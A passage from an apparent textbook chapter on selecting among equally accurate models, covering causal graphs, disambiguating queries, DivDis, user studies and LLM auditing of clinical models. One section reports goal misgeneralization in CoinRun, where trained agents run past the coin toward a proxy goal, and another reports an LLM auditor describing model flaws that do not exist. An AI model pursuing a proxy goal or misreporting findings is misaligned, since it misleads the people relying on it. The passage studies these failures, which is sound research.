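Changing the training data can change which model scores best. If the analyst adds a copy of every training case and randomises the shortcut's value in the copies, the shortcut model is right for 98% of the originals and about 50% of the copies, or 74% overall. The sound model stays at 94%, so it is now clearly more accurate. Cooke and Jung did something similar with edited chest X-rays. Adding these to the training data raised the AUC by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of the six diseases. This remedy needs no cases from the new location, but someone must know what to randomise. It also discards any real information in the shortcut. Where new data are available,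 the analyst can combine the two remedies by training candidates with and without the suspect feature and testing them on the new cases.

### Three causal graphs that fit equally well

Sometimes the candidates fit exactly equally well, and no tolerance or amount of ordinary data can separate them. This happens with causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose a survey records stress ($X$), poor sleep ($Y$) and headaches ($Z$). People with more stress have more headaches, but among people who sleep equally badly, stress and headaches are unrelated. Three graphs imply this pattern:

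- $X \to Y \to Z$: stress causes poor sleep, which causes headaches.
- $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$: headaches cause poor sleep, which causes stress.
- $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$: poor sleep causes both.

They fit equally well because one can write the same probabilities in three ways:

$$P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y) \;=\; P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y) \;=\; P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y).$$

More survey responses would not help tell the graphs apart unless the analyst assumes more about the form of the relationships. The choice of graph still affects what to do, because reducing stress prevents headaches only if the first graph is right.

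Now a sleep researcher says that stress causes poor sleep. This rules out the second and third graphs, in which the arrow between $X$ and $Y$ points the other way. It also determines the direction of the arrow between $Y$ and $Z$, which the researcher didn't mention. If headaches caused poor sleep as well, the graph would be $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$. Stress and headaches would then be unrelated in the whole sample but related among people who sleep equally badly, for the same reason that smoking and pneumonia were unexpectedly related among people with a cough. The survey shows the opposite, so the second arrow must run from sleep to headaches.

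In 1995, Christopher Meek turned this kind of reasoning into a set of rules. The one used here applies when $X \to Y$ is known, $Y$ and $Z$ are connected, and $X$ and $Z$ are not. The arrow must be $Y \to Z$, because the reverse would create a pattern that the data rule out. Another rule prevents loops by requiring $X \to Z$ when $X \to Y \to Z$ is known and $X$ and $Z$ are connected. Two more rules cover arrangements of four variables. Applying the four rules repeatedly finds every arrow that follows from the data and the expert's statements, if no hidden factor influences two of the variables and the independences in the data reflect the graph.

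The number of graphs that an expert's statement rules out depends on which arrow it concerns. A chain of ten variables has ten equivalent graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point, with all arrows leading away from it. If the expert knows that the first variable causes the second, only one graph remains, but if they know only that the fifth causes the sixth, five remain, because the starting point could be any of the first five variables.

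### What a mistaken statement does

The same rules also spread mistakes. If headaches actually cause poor sleep, which causes stress, the researcher's statement makes both arrows point the wrong way. In the chain of ten, one false statement about the first pair can reverse all nine arrows. The researcher can't detect the error from the data, because the wrong graph fits exactly as well as the right one.

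The data can expose other mistakes. If one expert says that stress causes poor sleep and another says that headaches do, each statement is compatible with the survey, but together they produce the graph that the survey rules out. At least one of the statements must be wrong, though the analyst can't tell which from the survey. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) treats statements from people or language models as claims that the data can overturn, and exposes such conflicts. This is sensible, but it can't catch an expert's mistake about which of several equivalent graphs is right. The expert's statement matters most there, because the data can't distinguish between those graphs.

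Language models are an attractive source of such statements because they can comment on thousands of pairs of variables very cheaply. Researchers disagree about how far to trust them. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that their answers should never decide the direction of an arrow. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) sees more promise in them but objects to the existing tests. If the correct graph of a well-known benchmark appears in textbooks, a model may have memorized it, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can help with variables nobody has studied.

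An analyst can use their own data to partly check how well the language model, or a human expert, judges arrows. In most larger graphs, the data alone determine some of the arrows. The analyst can ask about those first and count how many answers match. If many don't, the model or expert shouldn't decide the remaining arrows. A good result is less conclusive, because the remaining arrows may be harder to judge, and the data may be wrong about some of the arrows used for the check.

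## Asking people about the cases on which the models disagree

The methods so far require an expert to read a model, state a requirement or draw a causal arrow. Many people who know a subject well can't do any of these, but they can give the right answer in a particular case. An analyst can therefore find a case on which the candidate models disagree and ask such a person which answer is right. This question is a *disambiguating query*, because the answer rules out some of the candidates.

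In the clinic example, one rule relies on the scan and the other on the staff's flag, and they disagree about 20 of the 1,000 patients. The analyst can find these 20 without knowing their diagnoses. If a doctor then diagnoses one of them, the answer favours the scan rule with a probability of 95%. With three disputed patients, the majority favours it with a probability of 99%. Had the analyst picked patients at random, it would have taken about 150 diagnoses on average to include three disputed ones. (To learn which rule is better at the new hospital, the analyst has to pick disputed patients from there.)

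### How many answers it takes

With a longer list of candidates, the analyst repeats four steps.

1. Run the remaining models on a pool of cases whose answers are unknown.
2. Pick a case on which the models split as evenly as possible.
3. Ask a person for the right answer.
4. Discard the models that gave the other answer.

A yes/no answer isn't guaranteed to remove more than half of the remaining candidates, so singling out one of $N$ distinct candidates takes at least $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ answers in the worst case. For the 1,365 COMPAS trees from the TimberTrek demonstration, 11 answers are enough if each question splits the remaining trees as evenly as possible. Ten answers wouldn't always be enough, because they have only 1,024 possible combinations.

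Eleven answers is the minimum, and it assumes there is always a case that splits the remaining trees evenly. Equally accurate models often agree. In the Catalan prison study, all 78 scoring systems agreed on nearly 70% of the people, so questions about those people would remove no systems. If 68 of the 1,365 trees differ from the rest on some case, the answer will probably remove those 68 and leave 1,297. At worst, every available case would separate only one tree from the others, and narrowing the set to one tree could take 1,364 answers.

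### When some answers are wrong

When models that disagree with an answer are discarded, a single wrong answer eliminates the right tree. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that the right tree remains after 11 questions is only $0.9^{11}$, or 31%.

The usual remedy is to keep every model and give it a weight $w$. If $e$ is the probability of a wrong answer, each answer changes the weights as follows:

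$$w_f \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-e)\,w_f & \text{if model } f \text{ gave the same answer as the person,} \\ e\,w_f & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $e = 0.1$, one wrong answer puts the right model behind a rival by a factor of nine. The next correct answer on a case where the two models disagree makes them level again.

This takes more questions. An answer that is wrong with probability $e$ carries at most

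$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information, which is 0.53 for $e = 0.1$. Singling out one of 1,365 trees takes 10.4 bits, so the analyst needs about 20 answers instead of 11. If the analyst uses recorded outcomes instead of a person's judgement, the number rises further. Accurate models for COMPAS get about 30% of people wrong, so even the best tree would contradict about 30% of the outcomes, and the minimum would be nearly 90. It is probably higher still for disputed cases, which tend to be harder to predict.

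The weights also assume that mistakes are independent. A doctor who misunderstands one kind of case will misjudge it every time, so asking again only increases the weight of the wrong models.

### Trees that make identical predictions

No answer can separate two trees that make the same prediction for every case. If the 1,365 trees had only 200 different prediction patterns, eight questions that each split the remaining patterns about in half would be enough to find the right one, but further questions could not separate the trees that share it.

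Duplicates can also lead an analyst to ask the wrong question. In *query by committee*, the candidates vote on each case and the analyst asks about the one with the most divided vote. A common measure is the *vote entropy*,

$$-\sum_{y} \frac{v(y)}{|C|}\,\log_2 \frac{v(y)}{|C|},$$

where $v(y)$ is the number of models that predict $y$ and $|C|$ is the size of the committee. Suppose 12 trees contain four patterns, and nine of the trees share the first.

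| | Pattern 1 (nine trees) | Pattern 2 (one tree) | Pattern 3 (one tree) | Pattern 4 (one tree) | Entropy, all trees | Entropy, one tree per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First borrower | default | default | repay | repay | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Second borrower | default | repay | repay | repay | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If each of the 12 trees had a vote, the analyst would ask about the second borrower. If each pattern had one vote, the analyst would ask about the first, and two patterns would remain whatever the answer. Asking about the second borrower would leave 2.5 patterns on average, assuming the four are equally likely to be right.

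### Active learning with a Rashomon set

Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, built a method called UNREAL on this idea. In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next, to train a good model with few labels. UNREAL first runs TreeFARMS on the labelled cases to get the full Rashomon set. It then uses every tree to predict every unlabelled case, groups the trees whose predictions all match, and keeps one arbitrary tree from each group. People label the case with the highest vote entropy among these trees. Finally, UNREAL adds the label to the training data and computes the Rashomon set again, so trees can enter the set as well as leave it.

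The argument for using a Rashomon set instead of a random forest, the more usual committee, is that a random forest also contains poor trees. These disagree with the others only because they are wrong, so the algorithm wastes questions on cases on which the good trees already agree.

Nguyen and colleagues tested UNREAL on Iris (a small set of flower measurements), MONK-1 and MONK-3 (artificial logic puzzles), Bar7 (records of whether customers accept a coupon for a bar), and COMPAS. They cut Bar7 and COMPAS to 200 cases each to save time.

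| Dataset | Labels at the start | Unlabelled cases | Runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 24 | 96 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| MONK-1 | 19 | 80 | 100 | 39 minutes |
| MONK-3 | 19 | 78 | 100 | 2.2 hours |
| Bar7 | 32 | 128 | 15 | 5.7 hours |
| COMPAS | 32 | 128 | 50 | 8.5 hours |

They compared their method with a committee of 100 random-forest trees, with labelling cases at random, and with DUREAL, a version of the method that keeps the duplicates. Both Rashomon methods beat the random forest on all five datasets, by up to 20% on MONK-1. On every dataset except Bar7, their lead grew with more labels.

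Removing the duplicates made little difference, and DUREAL, which keeps them, was sometimes slightly better. The researchers suggest that complex patterns can be written as a tree in more ways, so keeping the duplicates gives these patterns more votes. This may happen to suit some datasets. Giving each pattern one vote also requires an assumption, which is that all patterns are equally plausible.

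The abstract claims that UNREAL converges faster in theory, but the paper leaves the proof to future work. The researchers argue that the method copes well with wrong labels, but they did not vary the share of wrong labels in any experiment. The answers came from the datasets, so the results show which questions are informative but not whether people can answer them.

The main problem for work with a live expert is speed, another case of the interaction bottleneck. Assuming a COMPAS run went through all 128 unlabelled cases, each question took about four minutes, because the program rebuilds the whole set of trees after every answer. An analyst could avoid this delay by computing the set once and then updating only the weights, but no new trees could then be added.

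### One network with several answers

A committee helps only if its members don't all make the same mistake. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows the problem when people are asked about the cases on which a single model is least certain. A model that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong about exactly the cases that would expose it, so people are never asked about them. Training several networks from different random seeds does not solve this, because they tend to learn the same easy pattern.

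Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore deliberately trained models that fit the same data but disagree on other cases. They imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal and one that looks at the background would both label this dataset perfectly, but one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

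Their method, DivDis, uses a network with one shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. It needs labelled training data and a second set of unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{Error}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \text{MI}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \text{Reg}(f_i).$$

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how well you can guess one head's prediction from the other's. The third keeps a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

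Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because one head could use the same feature as another and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. If both labels are equally common, the mutual information between these heads would be one bit, the same as between two identical heads. Mutual information is lowest, at zero, when the heads' answers are independent, in which case they disagree on half of the images if the labels are equally common.

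After training, the program ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels. In an artificial task where each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, one label was enough, whereas choosing images at random took 32 labels.

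They then modified several standard datasets so that a shortcut predicted every training label. In the bird data, for example, all waterbirds appeared over water and all landbirds over land. The table shows accuracy on the group where the model did worst, such as waterbirds over land.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Best of two earlier methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
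| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The earlier methods had no access to the unlabelled images and relied on a few training examples that contradict the shortcut, so their poor results are unsurprising. In a fairer comparison, other methods also received some labels from the new setting. On the birds and one of the face tasks, DivDis with four labels beat two ways of retraining a network with 128 labels.

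Asking people questions helped little on its own. When the researchers trained two bird networks independently and chose between them with the same procedure, accuracy in the worst group was 36.0%. Both networks had learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice.

Two medical experiments used data with natural shortcuts. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, DivDis detected tumours with an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best rival method. The other experiment was on detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to know which X-rays show one.

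### When no head has learned the right feature

Finding more than two features is harder. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for the easiest feature was 99.4% accurate when only that feature was informative. The best head for the hardest feature was 53.4% accurate in the equivalent test, barely above chance, although a network trained on that feature alone reached 68.7%. A person who wanted a model that used the hardest feature could therefore have answered every question correctly without getting a useful one.

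*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined this weakness in DivDis and in D-BAT, a similar method that *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced at about the same time. D-BAT trains models one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with the earlier ones on all the unlabelled images. The researchers assumed a judge who always picks the best candidate, so their results measure only whether a good candidate exists.

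Each method needed a particular kind of unlabelled data. DivDis aims for a rule that disagrees with the shortcut on half of the unlabelled images, so it suits data where the shortcut is right for the other half. D-BAT suits data where the shortcut is always wrong, because the correct rule then disagrees with it on every image. A method lost up to 30 percentage points when the data didn't suit it. An analyst doesn't know in advance how often the shortcut fails on the unlabelled images, but could estimate this by labelling a random sample.

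The network matters as well. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and the best combination differed between datasets. In one experiment with D-BAT, the researchers changed only the unlabelled images. A simple network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4%, while the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, rose from 56.7% to 77.0%.

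Training more candidates doesn't necessarily make up for this. On the birds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% as the number of candidates rose from two to five, and that of DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. (These runs used each method's second-best network.) Variety doesn't guarantee a good candidate either. Benoit and colleagues prove that one can have almost twice as many models as test cases, with any two of them disagreeing on at least half of the cases, and still have none that beats a coin toss. A network can represent far more rules than anyone could train, and whether the right one appears among the candidates depends largely on which rules the network learns easily.

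TreeFARMS finds every good tree in its class. DivDis and D-BAT differ mainly in that they give the analyst only a handful of candidates and no way of knowing which good models are missing.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises when a program learns to act rather than classify. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The program that controls the character, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error, and the coin is its only reward.

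In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from an independent replication.

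A second game shows that the training may not even imply the correct goal. The agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Only the designer can say whether this is a mistake, because it depends on whether the intended goal was "find lines" or "find yellow things".

If the designer foresees the ambiguity, more varied training is a simple remedy. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

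Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the intended goal in *CoinRun* without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded images of its first 50 steps in each. A program called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the coin hypothesis. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using that hypothesis as its reward.

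| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses, no human answer | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

The first row matters because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training was only 3.6 points better than this baseline, and ACE with one human answer was 16.2 points better. The answer added only 6.3 of those 16.2 points, since an agent that pursued both hypotheses at once already reached 65.4%. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of the levels. The researchers did not train an agent with the true reward on the same levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures come from a wrong goal and how many from lack of skill.

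The result is also hard to check because ACE is a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, where some of the researchers worked, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm generates hypotheses. Generating them is the difficult step, since the single question was useful only because one of the two hypotheses happened to be right. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE should solve many similar problems, but they tested it only on this game.

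### Measuring how easily people use a model

Two trees that make identical predictions can still differ in how easy they are to follow. People can help choose between them by giving their opinions or by completing timed tasks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly people could work out what a model predicts.

They start from the formula

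$$p(M \mid X) \propto p(X \mid M)\,p(M),$$

where $p(X \mid M)$ says how well model $M$ fits the data $X$, and $p(M)$ is a preference that does not depend on the data. Analysts often express this preference through a formula, such as a penalty on each leaf. Lage and colleagues estimated it from experiments. A participant sees a tree and the facts about one case, and has to give the tree's prediction. The model's score is a fixed maximum time minus the average response time.

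Computing accuracy takes much less effort than testing people, so the researchers found the accurate models first. For each dataset, they trained 500 trees with random settings and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 80% for predicting from census data who earns over $50,000 a year, and the best trees reached 83%. For predicting which mushrooms are poisonous, the threshold was 95%, and the best trees reached 100%.

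They could not test every remaining tree on people. After each test, a statistical model estimated the response time for every untested tree from the results for trees that rely on similar features, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{estimated time} - \text{uncertainty}.$$

If one tree has an estimate of 12 seconds with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 14 seconds with an uncertainty of 4, subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 11 and 10. The second tree goes next because it might be much faster than estimated.

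A group of machine learning researchers responded faster over ten rounds for each dataset. Practice explains only a little of this, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster. The search ended with the tree that had the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, and the one that had the fewest features on the census data. A fixed penalty on the number of leaves might therefore have led to a less convenient census tree. In simulations, measuring the right quantity on a few cases could also work better than computing the wrong one exactly.

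However, speed is only part of what makes a model useful. A person may follow a short tree quickly and never notice that it relies on a shortcut, and the study did not test whether participants could spot errors. Lage and colleagues note that their method could use a different task, such as finding mistakes. They also mention earlier research in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. In a pilot study with paid online workers, times varied so much that the search was not worthwhile, so the researchers recommend testing the people who will use the model.

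### When questions can find the right model

Disambiguating queries work only if the right model is among the candidates, and disputed cases alone may not reveal that it is missing. On a disputed yes/no case, at least one candidate is always right, so the correct answer always favors some candidate. In the pneumonia example, if every accurate model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, the models won't disagree about these patients, so the analyst will never ask about them.

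As a simple safeguard, the analyst can also ask about some cases on which all the candidates agree. If the candidates share a mistake that affects 10% of these cases, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one affected case. An expert who rejects the unanimous answer shows that none of the candidates is fully right, and the analyst can then widen the tolerance or change the model class.

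The analyst also needs cases on which the candidate models disagree. Lee and colleagues treat two models as the same if they make the same predictions on all the unlabelled data, which is sensible unless a new kind of case arrives. An analyst who suspects this will happen can construct cases, for instance by switching "asthma" from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record or by moving a coin. But constructed cases can be so unusual that nobody can say what the right answer is. Real cases can have the same problem, because an image on which two heads differ strongly may be a bad photograph.

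Finally, someone must be able to judge the disputed cases. Anyone can recognise a cow in the desert, and a game designer knows which goal they had in mind. A pathologist can usually tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, perhaps after further tests. But nobody knows which of two defendants will reoffend, so an expert can only make another prediction, which may be worse than the models'. The analyst could wait two years for the outcomes, but these would be as noisy as the original data.

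## How well people choose among models

Asking questions, editing curves and browsing trees all rest on the assumption that human judgement leads to a better model. An experiment could test this. Researchers would take a set $R$ of nearly equal models and measure the accuracy $A(f)$ of each model $f$ under new conditions, such as at another hospital or in a later year. Experts who have not seen these results would then choose a model $f_E$. Their advantage over a random pick is

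$$A(f_E) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{f \in R} A(f),$$

and their advantage over accuracy alone is $A(f_E) - A(f_V)$, where $f_V$ is the model with the best validation score.

The experiment needs many sets of models as well as many experts. With only one pair of models, a guess is right half the time. If twenty experts share a habit, such as preferring whichever model uses more features, they will all be right or all be wrong about that pair, so their agreement is little evidence that they can choose well.

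Few studies measure anything like this. Wang and colleagues did not test TimberTrek on users. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer rated how easy it was to use, and Lage and colleagues timed how quickly people could follow a tree. The bird study did measure accuracy on images without the shortcut, but its participants knew what to look for. Hegselmann and colleagues came closest because they tested on later patients, but they studied only one team and one model. He, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *VMS*, reviewed 16 earlier tools for comparing models and found formal user studies for only four.

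### Choosing between models of hospital stays

He and colleagues then tested their own tool, VMS, designed for people who use models rather than build them. They trained four models to predict how long a patient will stay in intensive care: a decision tree, a random forest, and two neural networks for sequential data, an LSTM and a GRU. The models use 14 measurements, such as blood pressure and responses on a coma scale, for each of the first 24 hours, 336 features in all. VMS compares two models at a time in a grid with a row for each measurement and a column for each hour. A cell's colour shows whether the value is above or below average, and two bars show its importance in each model.

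The 16 participants came from the medical field at one university, and most were early in their careers. After a tutorial, they worked through three tasks while thinking aloud. The researchers hid the overall accuracy figures so participants would rely on their medical knowledge, but left in the charts of the models' errors for individual patients.

In the first task, participants only explored how features relate to predictions. In the second, they picked a patient for whom the random forest and the LSTM made similar errors, looked at each model's three most important features and said which model they preferred. Twelve preferred the LSTM, three the random forest and one neither. On the 40 patients loaded into VMS, the random forest had the lower percentage error (5.86 compared with 8.02), but on a larger set of 1,475 patients the LSTM was clearly better (4.10 compared with 8.11). Most participants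 therefore preferred the model that was more accurate on the larger set, even though it was less accurate on the 40 patients in VMS.

This is encouraging, but all 16 people judged the same pair of models. The random forest gave most features no importance, so anyone who simply preferred the model that uses more features would also have chosen the LSTM. No comparison group chose without VMS, and anyone who had looked up the errors on the larger set would have found the better model. One error was almost twice the other, so the two models weren't equally accurate. The larger set also came from the same database, so the study doesn't show whether people can pick the model that will stay accurate under new conditions.

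In the third task, participants ranked all four models for heart patients aged 66 to 70. VMS contained five such patients. Participants tended to rank the decision tree last, but no two models differed significantly in rank. On 126 patients in this age group, the GRU had the lowest error (2.85), followed by the LSTM (3.39), the decision tree (4.99) and the random forest (5.15), which participants had generally ranked above the tree.

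Some of their comments did contain knowledge that might help at other hospitals. Two participants pointed out that a high dose of oxygen suggests a machine is helping the patient breathe, which affects the breathing rate. A model that relies on the breathing rate might fail at a hospital that uses these machines differently, but the study did not include such a hospital.

### Overlooking a flaw in plain sight

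Two older studies suggest that people often miss a model's flaws even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some saw the model's formula and others only its output. In most of the experiments, the formula used either two features or eight.

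The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms added $700,000 and made the predicted price far too high. The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's output and gave them the information they needed to spot the mistake. But in the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

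The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned for participants who received no warning, but not for those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. Laypeople pricing apartments are very different from doctors choosing a model, so the effect may not carry over. Still, these results are a good reason to ask experts what they expect before showing them a model.

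In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 a year, and a tool that displays how it works. Six participants saw the curves of a GAM. The other five saw the output of SHAP, which divides each prediction of a more complex model into contributions from its features. The researchers had built six problems into the data or the questions, and counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

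| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary bins | Grouped working hours into four broad ranges | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
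| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Participants mostly noticed the last two problems, which were almost pointed out in the questions. The other four were visible only in the displays or the data, and there the participants noticed 11 out of 44, or 25%. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. The altered ages produced a tall spike at 38 in the age curve. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

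In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw displays with labels rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. They had less confidence in the model but were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or advise against using it. Across all versions, about two thirds considered the model ready for use. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

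None of these people had to choose between models. Comparing models might help, because a jump is easier to notice when it appears in one model's curve and not in another's. But the spike at 38 came from the data, so every accurate GAM would probably show it.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can inspect more curves than a person has time for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how reliably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finds flaws in prediction models. They used records from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. The eight models had almost the same AUC on later patients, from 0.789 to 0.794. Liu and Yang then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Each flaw was a group of patients with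 too low a predicted risk, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

Astra could send invented patients to a model and read its predictions, but could not look inside. It was asked to describe the model and list its problems, but was not told that anyone had planted a flaw. Astra audited each of the 24 altered models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. Liu and Yang's short detection program found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw. The flaws were also large; the jumps, for example, multiplied or divided the odds by 2.7.

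Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described a real step in the model that was too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the model did not do. Someone who rejected every model with a reported problem might therefore reject good ones.

Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect. Astra listed 601 of these in the unaltered models, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. For an ordinary statistical scan, which listed only its strongest candidates, 28% held. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a test on the training data, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held in later patients.

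An expert could use such an audit as a checklist, much like the warning about unusual apartments. Liu and Yang compared Astra with programs rather than doctors, so it is still unknown whether doctors would choose better with the checklist.

Other researchers use language models to judge whether a model makes sense. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), several language models rated formulas that correct a prediction model's errors, partly by whether the mechanism agrees with textbook knowledge. They could spot wrong biochemistry even in well-written formulas. Ratings differed least between the methods that produced the formulas on a high-school dataset, where textbooks offer little guidance, and the paper warns that such ratings do not replace laboratory expertise. Language models used this way are also biased against true relationships that no textbook contains.

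### Choosing the model that confirms a belief

Human experts can have the same bias. If they reject every model that surprises them, they can't learn from the data that they were wrong. A Rashomon set makes such models easy to reject, because choosing another model from the set hardly lowers the test score. Suppose a loan officer believes young borrowers are risky and picks a tree that assigns them a higher risk, although a hundred equally good trees ignore age. The tree's accuracy is not evidence for the belief, but someone who later reads the tree may mistake the age effect for an independent finding.

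Participants in a study by He and colleagues showed signs of this, tending to look for plausible explanations that supported their own beliefs. The opposite mistake is to invent a reason to accept a suspicious pattern. One data scientist in the survey by Kaur and colleagues approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

The stroke study gives a rough idea of what an expert would miss by rejecting every unexpected relationship. About 11% of the unexpected relationships held in later patients, as did one in three of those that had passed the test on the training data. Some of those that did not hold may still be real but too weak to confirm with the available patients.

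Supporters of expert choice can reply that an analyst can check whether a surprising pattern appears in every good model or only some, and report the result. If every good model contains it, as with prior crimes in the COMPAS trees, the expert can't avoid it without a visible loss of accuracy. If only some do, the data don't settle the question, so choosing a model without the pattern doesn't overrule strong evidence.

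A pattern can pass the check without being true, as the artificial spike at 38 probably would. A real pattern can also be missing from many good models if it affects few people. Suppose a combination of two drugs raises the risk of death from 10% to 20% for 0.5% of patients. A model that gives them a risk of 10% has an average logistic loss only 0.0002 higher than one that gives the correct risk. Even a model that gives them 5%, as if the combination were protective, adds only 0.0007. With a best loss of 0.3 and a tolerance of 1%, as before, both wrong models are in the set. A doctor who doesn't believe in the interaction could choose either of them, and the mistake wouldn't be noticeable in the overall score. To find out whether the interaction is real, the analyst has to look at the outcomes of patients who take both drugs.

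### The statistical cost of having a choice

Choosing from a long list also makes a test score less trustworthy. Suppose 1,365 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 test cases, the top score would be nearly 75% by chance alone. Anyone who picked that model for its score would overestimate its accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far off a score can be. If a model is fixed before anyone tests it on $n$ fresh cases, the probability that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For $N$ models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

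$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

| Number of candidates | Margin with 1,000 cases | Margin with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,365 | 7.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 1 million | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 trillion ($10^{12}$) | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

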